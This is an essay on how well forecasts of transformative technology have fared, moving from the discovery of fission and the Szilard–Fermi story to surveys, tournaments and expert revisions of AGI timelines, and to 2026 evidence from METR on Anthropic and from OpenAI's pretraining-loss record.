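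Badash and colleagues explain why fission surprised physicists. Even the optimists imagined only improvements to known processes, which broke small pieces off a nucleus, and nobody expected a heavy nucleus to break in two. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released about 200 million electron volts. Bohr exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him.

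A forecaster in 1936 could have drawn excellent graphs of the efficiency of proton beams, and they would have told him nothing about this.

### How far Szilard saw

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, did foresee part of it. He read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and thought about it as he walked around London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls realizing as he crossed a street that an element which absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. Those two neutrons would split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After eighty doublings, there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in a pound of uranium. Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply, because the reaction would produce the neutrons needed to keep it going.

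In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described the chain reaction and its critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep one going. He named uranium and thorium among the elements with enough energy to break up. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard did not know which element would work, or when anyone would find it. He first favored beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to pay someone to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. By late 1938 Szilard had ruled out indium as well. On 21 December, the month Hahn and Strassmann found their barium, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He heard about fission in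 January and canceled the letter by telegram.

The physicists who ignored Szilard had some excuse. He had first gone to Rutherford with a different scheme, which relied on the same inefficient collisions that Rutherford had just dismissed, and by Szilard's own account Rutherford threw him out of the office. Szilard was not yet a nuclear physicist and could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he would in Russia. Szilard also kept the worked-out version of his idea secret from people who might have taken it up.

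His later judgments were mixed too. In January 1939 he thought nuclear power would not be worth its cost, and in March he thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an airplane. A colleague in 1934 could not have known that the chain reaction was the idea to believe.

### Ten percent

The story of Fermi's doubt also comes from Szilard. Around the beginning of February 1939, he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep any work on chain reactions secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if they might die of it.

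Yudkowsky's number is right, because a 10% chance that something will work is a 90% chance that it won't. But his phrase "90% confident that it was impossible" makes Fermi sound as if he had ruled it out. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published later on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, tells the story in its original form. Every version relies on Szilard's memory of the argument, which he recorded on tape some twenty years later and in which he had taken the side opposite Fermi's.

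Fermi's ten percent was also not a timeline but an estimate of the result of an experiment that nobody had done. He had thought of the chain reaction independently, had discussed it at a meeting in Washington and was preparing to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them on 3 March, and Fermi soon detected them in his own experiment. These results made his estimate out of date within about five weeks.

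Fermi's estimate of ten percent may have been fair. He later explained that a slightly higher or lower number of neutrons could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. Early measurements gave averages of 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the true figure is about 2.5. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one of them happening doesn't show that the estimate was bad. However, Szilard says he saw immediately that the fragments of a uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons and must shed some. Robert Oppenheimer, who had just "proved" that fission was impossible, suggested the same thing within minutes of seeing the evidence. Fermi could probably have given a somewhat higher estimate.

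Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi said about a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. That would be much better evidence, but Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't kept the citation, so the remark should count for little until someone finds the source.

### Once the pieces were known

The discovery of fission changed what people could forecast. Newspapers wrote about atomic bombs throughout 1939, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known such weapons were conceivable. In Britain, George Thomson thought fission had an even chance of providing a power source and a much smaller chance of producing an explosive. Many nuclear physicists assumed that if anyone built a bomb, the next generation would. Bohr said in April that building one would take "the entire efforts of a country".

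Bohr was roughly right about the effort, since the United States spent two billion dollars. The physicists who expected a longer wait had not expected any government to spend so much. They had also overestimated how much material a bomb required. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than tons.

Once they had that number, people could make a schedule. In July 1941 a secret British committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, so the work took four years rather than the two and a half the committee expected. The forecast was still good enough to use in planning a war. It fits Yudkowsky's exception for people inside the leading project, but it looked further ahead than the year or two he allows everyone else.

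Fermi had an even better measure, the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows. In 1941 his team measured a k of about 0.87 in a stack of graphite and uranium. Purer materials brought k above 1 in the summer of 1942, and on 2 December the full pile ran under the stands of a Chicago sports field. Anderson, who worked on the pile, later wondered why Szilard invented the chain reaction but Fermi built it, eight years later. One possible answer is that there was little to build and nothing to measure until somebody discovered fission.

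### Counting the forecasts that nobody quotes

Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because their predictions were wrong. People rarely collect correct predictions that flight was decades away, because they aren't amusing. Yudkowsky says that key technologies "very often" seem decades away shortly before they arrive, but two examples can't show how often this happens.

The missing information matters because experts' pessimism can be informative even if stories like Wright's are common. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of being two years away and is otherwise decades away, and that leading researchers say "decades" nine times out of ten when that is true and three times out of ten when AGI is really two years away. Stories like Wright's would then be common, yet hearing the researchers say "decades" should still lower the 10% to under 4%. Their pessimism is uninformative only if they are equally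 likely to express it in both cases. To find out whether they are, someone would have to collect forecasts without first checking whether they came true.

Selected examples can also make forecasting look more reliable than it is. In his 1914 novel, Wells put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, and scientists announced it in early 1934. But he also predicted an atomic war in 1956 that did not happen, so his one close date does not show that novelists can date discoveries twenty years ahead.

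Many technologies arrived late. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022, fusion researchers first got more energy out of a target than their lasers had delivered to it, and that was still far from a power station. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in the 1950s that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter. Other projects finished on time. In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Engineers already understood rockets well enough to plan the project, and Congress paid for it.

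In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) reviewed the list. Judges decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computers and communications had. The review could identify expected inventions that came late or never, but not inventions that nobody had expected.

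Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They extrapolated each cost from various past dates and compared the results with what happened. The errors grew at a predictable rate the further ahead they forecast, so a forecaster could have given realistic error margins. But all 53 technologies already existed. The method needs past costs to extrapolate from, so it can estimate what solar panels will cost in ten years but could not have been used in 1936 to predict when fission would be discovered.

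AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty historical trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps, so such events are probably rarer than ten in forty suggests. Some of the ten would have surprised only people who hadn't seen the plans. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was much bigger than any ship before it, but it took years to build.

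The examples of Wright, Fermi and Bohr refute the common argument that if AGI were close, the people building it would say so. One counterexample would be enough, but even three can't show that AGI is close, or that the people closest to a technology usually misjudge it.

Whether AGI can be forecast depends partly on whether it requires a discovery as unexpected as fission. If it does, extrapolating today's trends will give the wrong date, either too early or too late. If AGI mainly requires more of what laboratories already do, forecasting it is more like forecasting Fermi's pile in 1941, and measured trends should help. People who extrapolate METR's time horizons are assuming the second. But Fermi knew that he needed k to reach 1, whereas they have to guess whether AGI requires a horizon of a month, a year or a career.

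## How forecasts of AI have fared

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

Some of those predictions have already failed, but until AGI arrives, a predicted date can be shown wrong only if it was too early. We already know that a prediction of 1990 was wrong, but can't yet tell whether a prediction of 2090 is even further off. A list of failed predictions will therefore suggest that forecasters expect AGI too early, even if most of them expect it too late. Forecasts of smaller achievements are a fairer test, because some of these arrive sooner than people expected and others later.

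### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined how well experts predict when AI will arrive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when someone had given a range.

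Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). A date in that range is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

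AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. The published data has no column separating the two groups, but it has one for how each person arrived at the date. One entry in that column, "expert authority", seems to mean that the prediction rests on an expert's unexplained judgment. It appears 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and three other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error.

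Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. This doesn't show that any group knew more than the others. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, which could by itself explain the first row.

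Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions had looked much like the rest, often putting AI about twenty years away. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the failed predictions were bound to be short. A prediction made after 1950 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 62 years away.

Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, rests on a finding from psychology that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts when AGI will arrive may wait decades and can't repeat the task afterward.

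### Asking the researchers

A survey at least includes people who would never have published a date. In the 2016 round of Grace's surveys, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated within 122 years.

The usual objection to the longer figure, 122 years, is that researchers gave it only after considering individual occupations, including their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the median forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher by where respondents had studied, with 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. Someone who has just said 80 years for AI researchers can't consistently say 45 years for all occupations. If this explains the gap, the longer figure may mainly reflect how hard people find it to imagine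 a machine doing their own job.

But the objection also casts doubt on the shorter figure, so neither number is a reliable guide to what researchers believed. A machine that can do every task must be able to do AI research, and the people who said 45 years may not have considered that.

Other patterns in the answers don't suggest much special knowledge either. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. By 2023, the forecasts of people who had studied in Asia were only 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

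The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, and some of these now have answers.

| Milestone | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | Early 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
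| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | Chatbots could do it by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | An AI beat the top human score in 2025 |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. The best human entrant had scored 90.

Another long forecast failed even sooner. In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Institute offered a million dollars each. The combined answer was 27 years. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reported that the AI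 relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast from 17 people for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question had stricter criteria, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

These two big errors overstate how inaccurate researchers' forecasts are in general. If a forecast of 27 or 34 years was made in the past decade, the only error that could have shown up by now is that it was far too long. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to match surgeons in about 2053, which could still be right. The 20 milestones they expected within ten years are a fairer sample, since all of those dates have now passed. AI reached the essay milestone earlier than they expected and the laundry milestone later.

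### Thirteen years in one year

In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. By the summer of 2022, that date had moved only to 2060. Between then and the fall of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

The expected date of AGI moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys but, oddly, forecasts for the intermediate steps barely changed. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

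Part of the explanation may be that a median exaggerates changes of mind when the forecast is very spread out. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, an average rise of only about 1.3 percentage points a year. At a steady rate, that meant about a one in three chance by 2047. The 2023 forecast raised this to one in two, which is a real change but sounds much smaller than a 13-year shift in the median.

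The medians also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Small fixes to the code and data moved the 2022 median by a year.

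Other groups moved in the same direction. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers whose median forecast for AI that can do almost all human tasks was 2060. It also reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

A long series of changes in one direction suggests that forecasters have been reacting too slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year. She already has a reason to say 50% today. If she uses her evidence fully, she can expect to change her mind, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction. The pattern doesn't prove that forecasters were slow, because the surveys have only a few rounds and one large surprise could explain one large revision.

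The heading AI Impacts gave to the 2024 round suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Officials who rely on that survey's date of 2047 are using opinions that researchers gave less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### What the tournament forecasters missed

Forecasting tournaments give people more reason to try hard than surveys do because they reward accuracy, and they also attract superforecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

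Four questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three concerned scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

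| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four tests. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all four tests, so the results count as closer to one surprise than to four.

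Forecasters had already been surprised in the same way. In July 2022 Eli Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". Many people in the tournament made their forecasts at about the same time or later, and they underestimated progress on both tests again.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so the results don't suggest that they were pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

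Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The first rule did well partly because the organizers had asked about many unlikely events that didn't happen, and it would have done terribly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is a point in favor of METR's way of forecasting over asking people for their forecasts.

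The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. In less than three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen most of the way to the median forecasts for the end of the year.

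The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's older trend, though AI was already improving faster. At the forecast rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. But when the institute asked the experts directly when it would reach eight hours, their median answer was 2030. They seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow down.

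One-year forecasts have done better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's review, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, found that the median forecast was mostly close on tests related to AI research. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the respondents expected a best score of 88%, for example, and the actual best was 81%. Their largest error was expecting AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

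### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed record of how its forecasts have changed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland lists his own and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Some of the older entries are reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different events.

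| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart by the start of 2026, but they did not converge entirely independently. In 2024, Lifland moved his forecast earlier, which he thinks was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his later in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed.

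In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed its date back from 2027 to 2030 or beyond. Lifland objected that they were comparing the most likely year with a median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030, so she could give both dates without changing her mind. The medians did shift later during 2025, Kokotajlo's by about two years and Lifland's by about four.

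Their reasons were that gains from training larger models seemed to have slowed, Lifland had found errors in the group's own model, and in a METR experiment, AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Others also expected a longer wait. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) extrapolated a 170-day doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do, and put AI that reliably does month-long tasks about four years away. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in November 2026, the same growth would take just over two and a half years.

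Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

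At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so events the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in about December 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computation to slow, which pushed both dates later.

The 65% is a rough figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, and different ways of averaging gave results from 58% to 84%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace they had meant to predict, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. They later raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90% in August.

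In April 2026 the forecasts, which had been moving later, moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they revised their forecasts because AI had improved at programming over the previous three to five months faster than they had expected. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

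The largest surprise came on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's evidence from Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Twelve weeks earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then. They judged that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February they had judged it to be behind. They now put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

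One such surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad, but it shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. Kokotajlo's revisions look better than the surveys' in one respect, because they have gone in both directions. But his median was no closer at the start of 2026, when it was about five years away, than at the end of 2022, when it was between four and five years away.

### Shane Legg's 2028

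If AGI arrives in the next few years, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, will probably be credited with predicting it. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He had reached the 2028 date mainly by extrapolating the growth of computation and data.

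In 2011, Legg's forecast of 2028 was 17 years away, within the range of 16 to 25 years that was most common in Armstrong and Sotala's data. Somebody who knew nothing about the subject could have picked the same date that year by giving the usual answer. But Legg kept the date as it came closer, while somebody who kept predicting AI in about 20 years would have been saying something like 2043 by 2023.

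A forecaster can stick to the same date for years and still be wrong. Moravec also extrapolated computing power and arrived at a date of about 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar trends to predict that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If enough people extrapolate from slightly different assumptions, someone will be right about almost any year, and people will remember that forecaster.

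Comparing Legg's forecast with the 2016 survey of researchers shows roughly how much the arrival of AGI in 2028 would count as evidence of his skill. His forecast rose by about four percentage points a year in the decade before 2028 and just under two a year afterwards, so it gave 2028 a chance of between 2% and 4%. The survey gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, or about 1.1 points a year. AGI in 2028 would therefore be two to four times as likely on Legg's forecast as on the survey's, which is about as much evidence of skill as correctly calling one or two coin tosses. His success would be a little more impressive than that because he made his forecast five years before the survey.

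Better evidence would have to come from repeated predictions. Someone who is right one time in ten by luck will be right twice in a row only one time in a hundred, if the predictions are independent. AGI arrives only once, so the repeated predictions have to be about smaller events along the way. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to do every task before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025, so people with different timelines often disagree about the next year as well. One could test Legg's method by checking what it implied about 2015 or 2020. His reasons matter too, since he would be right about the date for the wrong reason if AGI arrived in 2028 because of an idea that has little to do with computation.

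In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on short-range questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. Optimists and pessimists did about equally well on the short-range questions, so those results gave little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### Which part of a forecast to use

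Since 2016, forecasters' dates have mostly been too late for mathematics and tests of knowledge, and at least sometimes too early for robots, so no single correction fits them all. There is some reason to move the researchers' dates for AGI earlier if AGI means intellectual work, but less reason if it includes every physical task, because a task such as laundry could delay AGI under that definition.

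Errors in AI forecasts have grown quickly with how far ahead the forecasts looked. The forecasts for 2025 were good enough to plan a year's work around, even though the revenue forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Over three years, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of four questions about AI an average probability of less than 10%. Nobody can yet measure the error in forecasts of AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Short-range forecasts can still be wrong, as the AI Futures Project found between August and November.

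The early end of the surveys' forecasts has been steadier than the middle. Here are the dates that researchers gave for machines that can do every task:

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The dates in the first column are within four years of each other, while those in the second differ by up to 14 years. Consistent dates can still be wrong. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, which was the likely outcome under a 10% forecast. But a government preparing for a 10% chance would have concluded from any of the three surveys that it had less than ten years. One planning around the median would have had to move its deadline 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023.

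## Whether people inside the leading laboratories can see it sooner

Most of those forecasters had to work from public information. Yudkowsky exempted insiders at the leading project from his claim about forecasting. If he is right, insiders should be able to learn things from their data that they couldn't learn from public data, and their data should also narrow the range of dates a sensible person could believe.

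In November 2026, outsiders got an unusual look at what insiders know. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace on November 5, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text on November 22.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of two or three full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked nor was able to try the unreleased models itself.

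METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across the tests, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

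Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of other companies.

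Outsiders usually plot a model at its release date, but METR could instead use the date when most Anthropic employees got access, and could include models that Anthropic never released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), says this made a real difference. From public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. He thinks the internal scores rule that out.

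### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had contributed substantially in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

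Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. In her model, progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Because the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, she uses a range of two to three.

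Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only to the work, the work has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to roughly ten times.

Anthropic employees gave a similar number. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic had reported a figure of 4 in April, and Ryan Greenblatt had responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought even this was very unlikely if it meant AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast.

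The 80% may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments, and estimates that allowing for this puts AI's share below 50%. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45.

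If labor and computation grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. AI is arguably still indirectly responsible for the extra computation if Anthropic added it because AI had made researchers faster. Even then, the acceleration would be easier to interrupt than one that came from AI's work alone, because the extra computation costs money and needs chips.

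### A record of prediction

Developers begin making a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, which is called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this loss log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most methods for improving AI are ways to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

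The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right piece. This assumes OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
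| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The differences look small, but much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict, so a modest change in the average can come from a large improvement on the hard parts.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. OpenAI had kept the sample out of the models' training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the first rate, the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years, and the further fall to 0.69 would take more than three. At the second rate, the first fall would take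 one year and the further fall between five and six months.

The second line covers less than a year, so it could easily change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other problems. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It has also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

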